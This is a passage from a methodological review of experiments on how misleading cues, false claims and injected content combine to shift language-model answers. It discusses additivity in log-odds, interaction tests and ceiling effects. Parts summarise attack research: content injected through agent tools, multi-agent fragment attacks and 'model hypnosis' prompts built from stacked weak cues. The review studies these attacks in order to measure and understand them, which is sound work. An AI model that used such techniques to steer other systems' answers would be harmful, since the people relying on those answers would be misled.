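*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) has a better design to copy. The researchers asked GPT-4o to recommend one of two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added cues to the description of one of them. Unlike injected errors, these cues were claims that a seller might truthfully make, and neither answer was wrong.

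At equal prices, the model chose a product with a strong best-seller claim in all 144 trials and one with a neutral factual sentence about 99% of the time, so counting choices was not enough to tell the cues apart. Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the model chose it only half the time. This price increase, called the cue's *price-equivalent*, was 12.9% for the best-seller claim and 2.0% for the neutral sentence.

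The test of combinations used three weaker cues: a claim that over 1,000 customers had chosen the product, a recommendation from a store associate, and a notice that only five were left. Each cue had a fixed slot in the description, and when a cue was absent, a plain sentence about a serial number, a barcode or a user manual filled its slot. Every version therefore had three added sentences, and any constant effect of a filler cancels out in the interaction formula. The experiment covered all eight conditions on six pairs of products, with 1,440 trials per condition.

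| Interaction | Price-equivalent, in percentage points (95% interval) | Log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity and recommendation | +2.7 (−2.6 to 7.9) | +0.19 (−0.53 to 1.17) |
| Popularity and scarcity | −0.6 (−4.1 to 2.8) | −0.08 (−0.99 to 0.56) |
| Recommendation and scarcity | +4.4 (−5.9 to 14.6) | +0.50 (−0.20 to 1.11) |
| All three | −5.7 (−12.7 to 1.3) | −0.08 (−0.95 to 1.03) |

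Every interval includes zero. Buecheler and colleagues describe this as "no detectable interaction" rather than claiming that the effects add exactly, because the intervals from six product pairs are wide. The interval for recommendation and scarcity extends to 14.6 points, more than the whole price-equivalent of the strong best-seller claim. For popularity and recommendation, the upper limit of 1.17 in log-odds would mean odds about three times the additive prediction.

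These data rule out interactions of more than 5 points in either direction only for popularity and scarcity. Buecheler and colleagues also suggest that an auditor could estimate the effect of a combination from measurements of single cues. That is a reasonable working assumption, but the data don't establish it because they cover only one model and one cue of each kind.

The two scales can disagree in principle. In a simple model of choice, a cue's price-equivalent is its effect in log-odds divided by the model's sensitivity to price. In the main experiment, each percentage point added to the price lowered the log-odds by about 1.1 without a cue, but by only about 0.3 with the strong best-seller claim. When sensitivity varies that much, effects that add in log-odds need not add in price. Reporting both scales guards against a conclusion that holds on only one, although intervals this wide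 could easily include zero on both.

### When half the conditions can only give zero

Even a complete set of eight conditions may not be enough to estimate an interaction. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) studied unwanted content that enters an agent through its tools. The experiment switched three mechanisms on and off. Name binding determines which program runs when the agent calls a tool by name, event triggering reactivates stored content when something happens in the system, and propagation carries content into other sessions or agents. The table shows the share of runs in which the model's response reflected the injected content.

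| Mechanisms switched on | Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination without name binding (four conditions) | 0% | 0% |
| Name binding only | 95% | 45% |
| Name binding and event triggering | 100% | 50% |
| Name binding and propagation | 70% | 50% |
| All three | 72% | 50% |

The interaction formula can't test whether name binding and propagation add up on Gemini, because switching off name binding removed the injected content itself, leaving no injected content to propagate. The formula gives 70 − 95 − 0 + 0 = −25 points. This looks strongly sub-additive, but it is just the difference that propagation made when the content was present. Using log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because they are infinite at 0%.

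Only the four conditions with name binding contain information about how the other two mechanisms combine. On Gemini, their interaction is 72 − 100 − 70 + 95 = −3 points. With about 20 runs per condition, the margin of error is around 30 points, so the true interaction could be large in either direction. Wang fits no interaction terms and concludes that the design cannot answer the question. Wang also withdrew an interaction statistic from an earlier experiment because the data from its individual runs had not been released.

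The same problem would arise in a test that combined "false note in the memory store" with "memory search switched on". Neither can change the answer without the other, so they are certain to interact, and the test can't show how the model weighs two errors. Testing that requires sources that can each reach the model alone. The experimenter should also record which sources entered the context. If a hint makes the search step more likely to select the false note, the two sources can interact before the model reads either.

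### A checklist for combination tests

- State the scale before collecting data, along with the smallest interaction that would matter. If there are more than two possible answers, specify whether the odds compare the target answer with the correct answer or with all other answers. Publish the rate for every condition, so that readers can check the result on another scale.

- Leave room below the ceiling. A pilot test of each source alone is enough to check this. If the clean rate is 0.05 and each source alone reaches 0.60, adding probabilities predicts an impossible 1.15. The clean rate should also be above zero, and it deserves extra trials if the scale is log-odds. In the hint-and-memory example, more than half of the statistical variance in the log-odds interaction comes from the clean condition, because target answers are so rare there.

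- Use neutral fillers, and test them on every model. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that outputs a choice and its probability instead of text. When two products each had a neutral sentence, Jev chose the one with a sentence about an identification code only 32% of the time. A strong popularity claim therefore had a price-equivalent of 16.6% against that filler, but only 2.0% against no added sentence.

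- Vary the order of the sources as well as the order of the answers. Buecheler and colleagues switched which product came first, because GPT-4o tended to prefer the first one, but they kept the three cues in the same order throughout. Their cues might combine differently in another order, especially as Li and colleagues found that models relied more on whichever claim was closest to the question.

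- Base the intervals on the number of different items, not the number of trials. One way to do this is to compute the interaction separately for each question and see how much it varies between questions. Asking six questions 1,000 times each gives a precise result for those six, but says little about the next question. In the seller-cue experiment, the price-equivalent of the strong best-seller claim was 10.0% for one pair of headphones and more than 26% for another.

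## Experiments with two or three sources at once

Few published experiments measure two sources separately and together. The largest is by Li and colleagues, who gave 27 models a claim from a user, a claim from a document, or both. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, eight Llama 3 and 3.1 models and 17 versions of Qwen3, all well behind today's leading models. The experiment used 1,221 five-option questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and 1,319 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, converted to multiple choice with four options.

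### Thirteen versions of each question

One CommonsenseQA question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the correct answer is a bank. A wrong claim from the user reads "The answer is department store, I assume", and one from a document reads "The answer is department store, documents say". Each question appeared in 13 versions: one with no claim, four with a single claim (from the user or a document, correct or wrong), and eight with two claims (every combination of correct and wrong, in both orders). A second set of prompts put the claims in a sentence about the question itself.

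The wrong claim repeated the model's clean answer if that answer was wrong, and otherwise supported the wrong option to which the model gave the highest probability. The model is therefore probably more likely to follow these claims than claims for a wrong option chosen at random, as in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment.

Both claims were sentences in the user's message, just above the question, and the prompts contained no actual documents. The experiment therefore compares two attributions within the same message. The attributions also differ in how confident they sound, since the user "assumes" or "reckons" while documents "state" or "indicate".

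### A small preference for documents

To measure the influence of each claim, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from a sum of terms:

log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁(clean answer correct) + b₂(user claim present) + b₃(user claim correct) + b₄(document claim present) + b₅(document claim correct)

Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong user claim shifts the log-odds by b₂, and a correct one by b₂ + b₃. Each combination of model, dataset, style of wording and order of claims has its own regression.

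They then compared how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on CommonsenseQA, a correct user claim multiplied the odds by 7.9 and a correct document claim by 10.5, a ratio of 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the document had more influence, which was the case in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. Across all combinations, the ratio averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. Models given further training after their initial training on text favoured documents more. In the Llama family, the average ratio was 1.19 before this further training and 0.85 after it.

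The preference almost disappeared when the claims appeared within a sentence about the question. The average ratio was about 0.85 for the bare claims, but for the reworded claims it was 0.97 on CommonsenseQA and 0.99 on GSM8K. The order of the claims also mattered more than their source. Li and colleagues convert the odds ratios into shares of the total influence. When the user's claim came last on CommonsenseQA, just before the question, the user's median share was 29.1% and the document's was 21.7%. When the document's claim came last, the document's share was 35.8% and the user's was 19.9%.

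The models' own knowledge accounted for an estimated 44.3% of the influence on average. This estimate is probably too high, because each regression includes the clean version of the question, where the predictor (whether the clean answer was correct) and the outcome are the same.

The regression can't show whether the effects of the user and document claims add in log-odds. It has no term for the two claims appearing together, so the effects add by construction.

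### Resistance and acceptance

Li and colleagues also measured whether models could tell helpful claims from harmful ones, using prompts with a single claim. They calculated two rates:

- *Resistance* = P(model keeps its answer | its clean answer was correct and the claim is wrong)
- *Acceptance* = P(model adopts the claim | its clean answer was wrong and the claim is correct)

A model that accepted every claim would have a resistance of 0 and an acceptance of 1, and a model that ignored every claim would have the reverse.

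Mean resistance was between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the dataset and the source of the claim, and mean acceptance was between 0.78 and 0.90. A single wrong sentence therefore changed 59% to 69% of correct answers on average. Models resisted wrong claims from documents less than those from users (0.31 versus 0.41 in one comparison) and accepted corrections from documents slightly more often (0.90 versus 0.87).

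If a model followed a fixed share of claims regardless of whether they were true, its resistance and acceptance would add up to 1. Here the averages add up to between 1.09 and 1.31, so the models could tell true claims from false ones, but only a little. Some of this ability may just reflect confidence, since a model is usually less sure of the answers it gets wrong and gives them up more easily.

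Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it resists fewer than half of the wrong claims but accepts at least half of the correct ones. Between 66.7% and 96.3% of the models met this definition, depending on the dataset and source. They did not calculate these rates for two claims together, so it remains unknown how often a model resists a wrong user claim when a wrong document supports it.

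### Joint shifts in bits and the ceiling

For pairs of claims, Li and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each model's probabilities moved from the clean condition. The table gives the average divergence, in bits, over all 27 models on CommonsenseQA.

| Claims | User alone | Document alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1.63 | 1.72 | 3.35 | 1.74 |
| Both wrong | 4.45 | 5.65 | 10.10 | 5.84 |
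| User correct, document wrong | 1.63 | 5.65 | 7.28 | 2.05 |
| User wrong, document correct | 4.45 | 1.72 | 6.17 | 1.70 |

The joint shift is far below the sum of the separate shifts in every row, and the same pattern holds on GSM8K. Li and colleagues conclude that simultaneous sources "interfere rather than stack". However, the ceiling on KL divergence could hide much of a second claim's effect.

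For correct claims, the ceiling probably explains most of the shortfall. A single correct claim raised the correct answer's log probability by 1.8 to 2.1 bits on average, close to the divergences of 1.63 to 2.16 bits on the two datasets. The two measures are close only when the model ends up almost certain of the correct answer, so one claim had already used up most of the available range.

The result for two wrong claims is consistent with very different conclusions. Suppose the target answer has a clean probability of 0.017, which puts the ceiling at 5.88 bits, and treat all other answers as one alternative. To match the averages in the table, the user's claim alone would have to raise the probability to 0.857, and the document's claim alone to 0.9825. If their effects add exactly in log-odds, both together would raise it to 0.99995, which is 5.88 bits. The observed 5.84 bits would correspond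 to a probability of 0.9976.

The difference is only 0.04 bits, but the odds at a probability of 0.9976 are 47 times lower than the additive prediction, an interaction of −3.8 in log-odds. An average over 27 models and more than a thousand questions can't detect such a small difference in bits, so the result for two wrong claims is compatible with both exact additivity and strong sub-additivity in log-odds.

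The ceiling doesn't explain one result on GSM8K, where a wrong document claim produced 2.89 bits of divergence alone but only 2.74 bits with a wrong user claim beside it. At the ceiling, a second claim would leave the divergence unchanged. The order of the claims may be responsible for the drop, because in half of these prompts the user's claim stood between the document's claim and the question. The difference is small, though, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

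Claims that contradicted each other largely cancelled. Qwen3-8B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, got 66% of questions right with no claims, 97% with one or two correct claims, 11% with one or two wrong claims, and 60% with one of each. Additivity in log-odds predicts this result for opposing claims of similar strength. The largest interaction that Li and colleagues report, −5.22 bits for a correct user claim and a wrong document claim, is therefore not evidence of interference, because KL divergence ignores the direction in which each claim shifts the answer.

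### What a log-odds reanalysis would have to show

Li and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer option, so they could run this analysis on their existing data. For every question and model, they would apply the interaction formula to the log-odds of the wrong option against the correct one. They would analyze the two orders separately and base the intervals on the number of questions. Near-certain answers would be less of a problem than in a test that counts answers, because the open models' probabilities come directly from their internal scores.

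To support Li and colleagues' conclusion, the interaction would have to be clearly negative when both claims favour the same answer, including on questions where neither claim alone makes the model nearly certain. An interaction close to zero, with a narrow interval, would mean the shortfall in bits came from the ceiling.

Even a clearly negative result could have two other explanations. The prompts had no filler, so the additive prediction double-counts any effect of simply adding a sentence. In the reworded prompts, the two claims differ only in their attribution, so a careful reader might take the second for a copy of the first and give it little extra weight.

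Another option is to add a user-by-document term to the regression and check whether this improves predictions of answers to new questions. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports a similar check on how models use the quality and independence of evidence. A pilot had found a large interaction between the two, but a larger test on six Qwen models did not confirm it. Adding interaction terms changed the log loss of predictions on new data by less than 0.0013. The seller-cue experiment by Buecheler and colleagues also detected no interaction in log-odds, although its intervals were wide.

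### Two cues about who the user is

Adding up distances can also produce a shortfall. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied cues that hint at a user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or youth slang. Their design is relevant because it compares pairs of cues with single cues, although the cues were not false and no answer was wrong.

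The experiment tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50 sets of matched conversations, each ending with a request for five film recommendations. Conversations with two kinds of cue contained two hints of each kind. The single-cue versions kept the two hints of one kind and replaced the other two with neutral phrases.

Yan and colleagues measured the shift by converting the plot summaries of the recommended films into numerical vectors and calculating the distance between the lists with and without cues. In the three models for which they give details, the shift from two cues together was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the shifts from each cue alone.

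Some of this shortfall may come from rephrasing rather than from the cues. In an invented example, any change of phrasing moves the recommendations by 0.10 and each cue moves them by another 0.10. Each cue tested alone would then produce a shift of 0.20, which predicts 0.40 for the pair. The pair would actually produce 0.30, which is 25% below the prediction even though the cues' own effects add exactly, because the prediction counts the effect of rephrasing twice. Yan and colleagues use a neutral baseline when they test single cues, but they don't subtract it from this prediction.

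Yan and colleagues' stricter test does correct for the baseline. GPT-4o tagged each film as associated with a particular race, gender or age group, or as neutral, and they applied the interaction formula to the share of tagged films. For the first kind of cue in each pair, none of 90 comparisons showed a significant interaction, and the average interaction was −0.0007. For the second kind, three of 90 did, all in one model. They present this as a test for super-additivity, but an average so close to zero gives little sign of sub-additivity either.

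The test probably gave a nearly null result partly because it counts one kind of film at a time. A race cue changes the share of race-tagged films, while a gender cue may hardly affect it. If so, the two cues' effects on that share add up as long as the gender cue doesn't interfere with the race cue. That condition is much easier to meet than additivity between two errors that support the same wrong answer. The measure could also easily miss small interactions. With five films per list, the share changes in steps of 20 percentage points, and a human annotator agreed with only 63% of GPT-4o's age tags.

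A broader search for interactions, which compared different groups with one another, found 12 significant results in 405 tests. In Llama-3-8B, changing the race cue from White to Black raised the share of race-tagged films by 26 points when the other cue suggested a woman, but by 10 points when it suggested a man. With Black and female cues together, the share of gender-tagged films rose by only 3 points over the neutral condition, compared with 8 to 14 points for the other combinations. In a list of five films, those that reflect one cue can displace those that reflect the other.

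The cues combined more simply in the models' internal activations than in their recommendations. Yan and colleagues compared the activations with and without cues, and tried to reconstruct the change produced by two cues together as a weighted sum of the changes produced by each alone. The average fit was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for the better single cue. For race and gender in Llama, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, whereas exact addition would give 1 and 1. It is unclear whether the recommendations depart from additivity because of the part of the activations that the weighted sum doesn't explain or because of a later step that turns activations into film titles.

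### How a second cue can weaken the first

A second misleading cue sometimes reduces the effect of the first. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) gave eight models decision problems that test for nine human biases, such as following the majority or underestimating how long a project will take. Each problem had a neutral version and a version worded to induce the bias. The bias score compares the model's answers to the two versions, and its magnitude ranges from 0 (the wording made no difference) to 1.

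The models received each problem with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, and after a message in which the user showed one of the same nine biases. Pairing every bias in the problem with every bias in the message gave 81 combinations. Each combination had 300 messages, for a total of 24,300 biased messages. The table shows the average size of the bias score for four of the eight models.

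| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased message increased the bias score in six of the eight models compared with no earlier message. The effect of a neutral message explains most of this increase, which Weerasekara and colleagues describe as amplification through exposure to biased reasoning. A neutral message alone raised the score in seven models, by 0.019 to 0.086. Replacing it with a biased message lowered the score significantly in five models, raised it significantly only in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and made no clear difference in the other two.

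The bias score measures the effect of the wording, so the change in score from a neutral to a biased user message is close to an interaction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.436 with a neutral message to 0.401 with a biased one, so the two cues were mildly sub-additive on this scale.

Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message triggers resistance that the model learned in training. The bias towards overoptimistic plans fits this explanation. Messages with this bias tended to express it indirectly, through short timelines. Biased messages increased the score in all eight models on problems that tested for this bias. However, these problems also came with messages showing the other eight biases, so indirect wording can't be the whole explanation.

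No model showed stronger suppression when the message and the problem involved the same bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change was −0.020 for matching biases and −0.026 for different ones, a difference well within chance. This fits less well with the idea that models recognise a particular bias and correct for it, which would make suppression strongest for matching biases. The results would fit better if models became more wary in general after a biased message, but the experiment can't test this directly because it did not vary how openly the user expressed the bias.

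The paper also describes its score in two different ways. The main text calculates it from two numerical answers, while an appendix describes it as 0, 0.5 or 1 for a single choice. Only the two-answer version supports reading the result as an interaction. Because the paper averages the absolute size of the score, erratic answers can look like stronger bias. Language models wrote and checked the messages, and each test covered only one exchange.

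The example of Australia's capital shows how suppression could affect two injected errors. The clean odds of Sydney are 1 to 9, and the false memory note multiplies them by four, giving a probability of 0.31. Suppose the user adds a pushy false claim that would double the odds on its own. If the effects add in log-odds, the odds become 8 to 9 and the probability 0.47. But if the claim also makes the model give the note less weight, so that the note multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability 0.25. The model is then less likely to answer Sydney than with the note alone, even though both errors support Sydney.

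### The opposite extreme and a comparison

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) report in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that text fragments that are harmless alone can cause harmful behaviour when they are combined in a multi-agent system. They use a full factorial design because testing each fragment separately would miss this effect.

| Study | Sources combined | Scale | Result | Main doubt |
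|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A user claim and a document claim | KL divergence in bits | Joint shift far below the sum; opposing claims largely cancel | The scale has a ceiling and ignores direction |
| *What Counts as Evidence?* | Quality and independence of evidence | Log loss on new data | Large pilot interaction not confirmed | These are properties of evidence, not separate sources |
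| Yan and colleagues | Two cues about the user's identity | Distance between film lists; share of tagged films | Distance 28–38% below the sum; almost no interaction in tagged films | The cues favour different films, not one shared answer |
| Weerasekara and colleagues | A biased user message and biased wording | Size of a bias score | Biased message weakened the effect of the wording in five of eight models | Two conflicting descriptions of the score |
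| Arif and colleagues | Fragments that meet at one agent | Attack success rate | High success only when the fragments meet | Messages travelled between agents by simulated routing |

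## Stacking many weak cues

A cue can be too weak for most tests to detect and still help determine a model's answer if many other cues favour the same answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the target answer with probability 0.05 (log-odds −2.94) in the clean condition. A cue that adds 0.3 to the log-odds raises the probability to only 0.066, and an experimenter would need about 3,200 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that change. But if there are twenty such cues and their effects add, the log-odds rise by 6.0 and the probability reaches 0.955.

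| Cues for the target | Cues against it | Net shift in log-odds | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | +6.0 | 0.955 |
| 15 | 5 | +3.0 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 8 | +1.2 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |

If each cue is equally likely to push toward or away from the target, the cues mostly cancel. Their net shift averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, so the probability typically stays between 0.01 and 0.17. Fifteen or more of the twenty would push toward the target only about 2% of the time. A large shift therefore usually means that something has made the cues push the same way, such as an attacker who selected them or a single mistake that produced several of them.

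### Irrelevant text that decides an answer

In August 2026, Boix-Adsera and Tessler reported that cues of this kind can control a model's answer, which they call "model hypnosis". Each prompt began with text that contained no instruction about what to answer and no evidence about the question, followed by a question with two possible answers. The text was a list of ten animals, a block of technical metadata with twelve fields, or a twenty-sentence story in which either the phrasing or the typing errors varied. These templates had 10 to 20 slots, each with 6 to 200 options. The questions were whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious.

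They tested 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each combination of model, type of text and question, they filled the slots at random 12,000 times, recorded the log-odds of one answer against the other, and fitted an additive equation:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁(s₁) + b₂(s₂) + … + b_L(s_L)

Here s₁ is the text in slot 1, b₁(s₁) is that text's effect in that slot, and L is the number of slots. The equation has no terms for combinations of slots, so it can predict new prompts well only if the effects roughly add.

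On prompts not used for fitting, the median R² (the share of the variation in log-odds that the equation explained) was about 0.75. The middle 90% of the fits ranged from 0.54 to 0.93, lower for typing errors and higher for metadata. An R² of 0.75 leaves a typical error half as large as the standard deviation between prompts (√0.25 = 0.5), so the equation is much better at describing the overall pattern than at predicting the log-odds for a particular prompt.

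Random prompts almost never have all their cues pointing the same way, so Boix-Adsera and Tessler also tested the prompts for which the equation predicted the strongest preference in each direction. The measured log-odds often followed the predictions far outside the range of the random prompts. On average, the gap between the two extremes was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. Additive effects would produce a gap of roughly that size. In the example of twenty cues, the gap between having all cues for and all cues against is 12, or nine times the standard deviation of 1.34.

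In one case, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to the moral question 6% of the time after a six-sentence story about a walk. One paraphrase of the story raised this to 99.93%, and another lowered it to almost zero. But these cues were not all weak. The rise to 99.93% is a shift of 10.0 in log-odds, or an average of about 1.7 per sentence. A single sentence with that effect would raise "yes" from 6% to 25%, which an ordinary single-cue test would detect.

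In the longer texts, each slot usually contributes a smaller share of the effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculate an effective number of contributing slots, which is 20 if twenty slots contribute equally and 1 if a single slot produces the whole effect. It was 17.6 out of 20 for paraphrases that changed Gemma-2-9B's answer about consciousness. Metadata was the main exception. When the model was asked whether it preferred 5 or 7, a priority field containing the number 5 could account for much of the effect, which makes it more like an ordinary hint.

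A large shift in log-odds doesn't always change the preferred answer. Animal lists changed it for most models and questions, but the other types of text did so less consistently.

### Reasoning models and transfer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the log-odds of the final answer can't be read directly. Boix-Adsera and Tessler instead sampled one answer per random prompt and fitted the additive equation by logistic regression. They then estimated the probabilities for each extreme prompt from 100 new answers. The table shows the results for four closed models.

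| Model | What varied | Answer counted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | "Yes" to being conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typing errors | "Yes" to causing one harm | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees with causing one harm | 8% | 76% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they show that reasoning before answering does not reliably protect a model. They don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose a text and question for the first three models in the table on which answers were already divided, and the GPT-5.6 Sol test used different cues and wording from the rest of the study.

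Some of the text was also more relevant than it seems. For example, the list that led Claude Sonnet 5 to say it was conscious included a chimpanzee, a whale and a dolphin. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may have a weak but real association with one of the answers, and that different models share these associations.

That would help explain why extreme prompts found on one of the 16 open models usually moved another in the same direction, especially within a model family. This transfer was clearly above chance for animal lists and for some of the paraphrases and metadata. However, the second model may move in the same direction and still give its original answer, and the transfer test did not include the closed models.

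In two models, the researchers also reworded the text around the animal list in 15 ways. This changed the log-odds considerably, but the slope of the log-odds against the animals' combined score stayed nearly the same. Rewording therefore mostly changed b₀ rather than the animals' effects. The study does not explain what happens inside the models to make the effects add.

### How much the cues interact

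In an appendix to the study, Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured the interactions directly. They gave each of ten slots a choice of two animals and tested all 1,024 possible lists, a factorial design with ten factors. They repeated this with 16 different sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separate effects of the animals accounted for 87.3% of the variance in log-odds, interactions between pairs for 9.5%, and interactions among three or more for 3.2%. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, for longer lists, and for lists of paraphrased sentences.

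Shares of variance understate the size of the interactions. If the additive part accounts for 87.3% of the variance and the interactions for 12.7%, the interactions are typically √(12.7/87.3), or 38%, as large as the additive part. But interactions with mixed signs would partly cancel in a prompt whose separate effects all push the answer in the same direction, which may be why the additive predictions stayed accurate for extreme prompts. The predictions were less accurate for lists that repeated an animal, although the additive model was fitted only to lists without repeats.

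### Whether known facts move as easily

None of the three questions has an agreed correct answer, and many models have no firm preference between 5 and 7. A model's answer to a factual question is harder to change if the model is confident. If the clean probability of a wrong answer were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the same twenty cues would raise it to only 0.04, and it would take 31 cues to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. Each cue may also have less effect on a factual question, because a list of animals has no obvious association with the capital of Australia, but the study did not test this.

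Other experiments show that wording can affect factual answers. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 347 exam questions for which seven models all gave the correct option the highest probability. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning increased wrong answers in most subjects, though by less in some subjects that mainly test recall. A model can give the correct option the highest probability without being confident in it, so some of these answers may have been easy to change. The experiment searched for the most damaging version of each whole question and didn't measure cues separately, so it can't show whether small effects of wording add up.

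Models can also give answers that depart from the facts in their prompt. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, kept the retrieved passages the same and reworded only the user's question. This reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the passages by up to 50%. Their measure counts any answer that the passages don't support, whether or not it matches a particular wrong answer.

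When a model answers from documents, a few sentences often matter much more than the rest. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) removed random sets of sentences from the context and fitted an additive equation to the log-odds of the model's original response. In one example, two of the 98 sentences about Antarctica in the context were responsible for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. This supports additivity for facts in documents, but it is a different case from many weak cues deciding the answer together.

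Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found clearer limits to additivity. Across four tasks, two of which involved answering questions about documents, equations with interactions matched the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than additive ones, which stopped improving as the data grew. But for the document questions the researchers measured *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. Perplexity is an exponential function of average log probability, so effects that add in log-odds generally won't add in perplexity. The choice of scale can't fully explain the limits, because additive equations also stopped improving on film reviews, where the researchers used the model's raw score, though that model was small and old.

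### Competing keywords within a question

*When the Wrong Key Wins* tests many cues on facts that a model has learned. The model reads a description of a scientist and chooses which of two people fits it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 461 of 1,084 questions incorrectly, even though separate checks had shown that it had learned the relevant facts. It could still choose the wrong person when the description mentioned an award or university that it associated more strongly with that person.

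The researchers selected up to six keywords in each question and neutralised them in every combination, giving up to 64 versions per question. They measured how each version changed the model's preference between the two names, using a difference in average log probability that is similar to log-odds. The table shows how the effects of pairs of keywords combined in 1,060 questions.

| Relation between two keywords | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
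|---|---|---|
| Competition: they favour opposite answers | 13.7% | 19.3% |
| Redundancy: removing both has less effect than the sum of removing each | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Synergy: removing both has more effect than that sum | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| None of these | 76.1% | 70.9% |

Only competition was clearly more common in the wrong answers, by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 8.7). This difference remained with a higher or lower threshold for a strong effect. The intervals for redundancy and synergy include zero.

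The labels "redundant" and "synergistic" describe the effect of removing keywords, which reverses the sign of the interaction compared with adding them. Suppose each of two keywords alone shifts the preference towards the wrong answer by 0.2, and both together shift it by 1.0. Adding them is super-additive, because 1.0 is more than the sum of the separate shifts, 0.4. But removing either one from the full question reduces the shift by 0.8, and removing both reduces it by only 1.0, which is less than the sum of the separate reductions, 1.6, so the pair counts as redundant. "Redundant" pairs are super-additive when added, and "synergistic" pairs are sub-additive. Neither type was more common in wrong answers, so this reversal doesn't change the main conclusion.

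The 0.6% figure for sub-additive pairs leaves out pairs in which either keyword is enough to produce the full effect. Removing just one keyword from such a pair changes nothing, so the pair is counted under "none of these". Super-additive pairs, at 9.2%, are therefore not necessarily fifteen times as common as sub-additive ones.

In the researchers' test on 91 wrong answers, neutralising two opposing keywords together did not help, but neutralising only the one that favoured the wrong answer raised the rate of correct answers from 37.9% to 52.4%. Neutralising only the one that favoured the right answer lowered it to 15.4%. Weakening a misleading cue can therefore restore a correct answer, but only if the cues that support the correct answer remain. This is good evidence that competing cues caused some of these errors, although it comes from one model and from keywords already in the question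 rather than injected false claims.

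## Repeating one false claim

Cues that favour the same wrong answer may all come from one source. Suppose one website names Sydney as Australia's capital, four others copy it, and a search step puts all five pages into the prompt. The prompt then contains five statements of the claim but only one piece of evidence for it.

Bayes' rule shows why a copied claim adds no evidence. Suppose one site would list Sydney as Australia's capital with probability 0.8 if that were true and 0.2 if it were false. Its statement multiplies the odds that Sydney is the capital by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A statement from a second, equally reliable site that checked the fact independently would multiply them by four again. A site that copies the first would list Sydney whether or not it is the capital, so its statement leaves the odds unchanged.

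The clean odds of Sydney are 1 to 9. The original page multiplies them by 4, which raises the probability of Sydney to 0.31, and adding four known copies of that page should not change it. A model that treated all five pages as independent would multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 and reach a probability of 0.99.

In practice, a reader often can't tell whether a text is a copy. If c is the probability that the second site copied the first, its statement multiplies the odds by

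(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

This is 4 when c = 0, 1.5 when c = 0.5, and 1 when c = 1, so it is reasonable for a second statement to have some extra influence. A model goes wrong when it gives likely copies nearly as much weight as independent sources.

### A formula for accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how a model's log-odds grow with the number of examples in its prompt:

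log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples, N is the number of examples, γ is the effect of the first example, and α sets how quickly the effect of each later example shrinks. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount. As α approaches 1, further examples add almost nothing.

The derivation starts from a Bayesian reader for whom each example adds a fixed amount of evidence. It then uses an earlier empirical finding that a model's error in predicting the nth example shrinks roughly as A/n^α, where A is a constant. Summing this over N examples gives about A × N^(1−α)/(1−α), so γ = A/(1−α). The discount therefore comes from a pattern in how models learn from their context. Nothing in the derivation concerns whether the examples are copies.

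The target answer becomes more likely than its alternative when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

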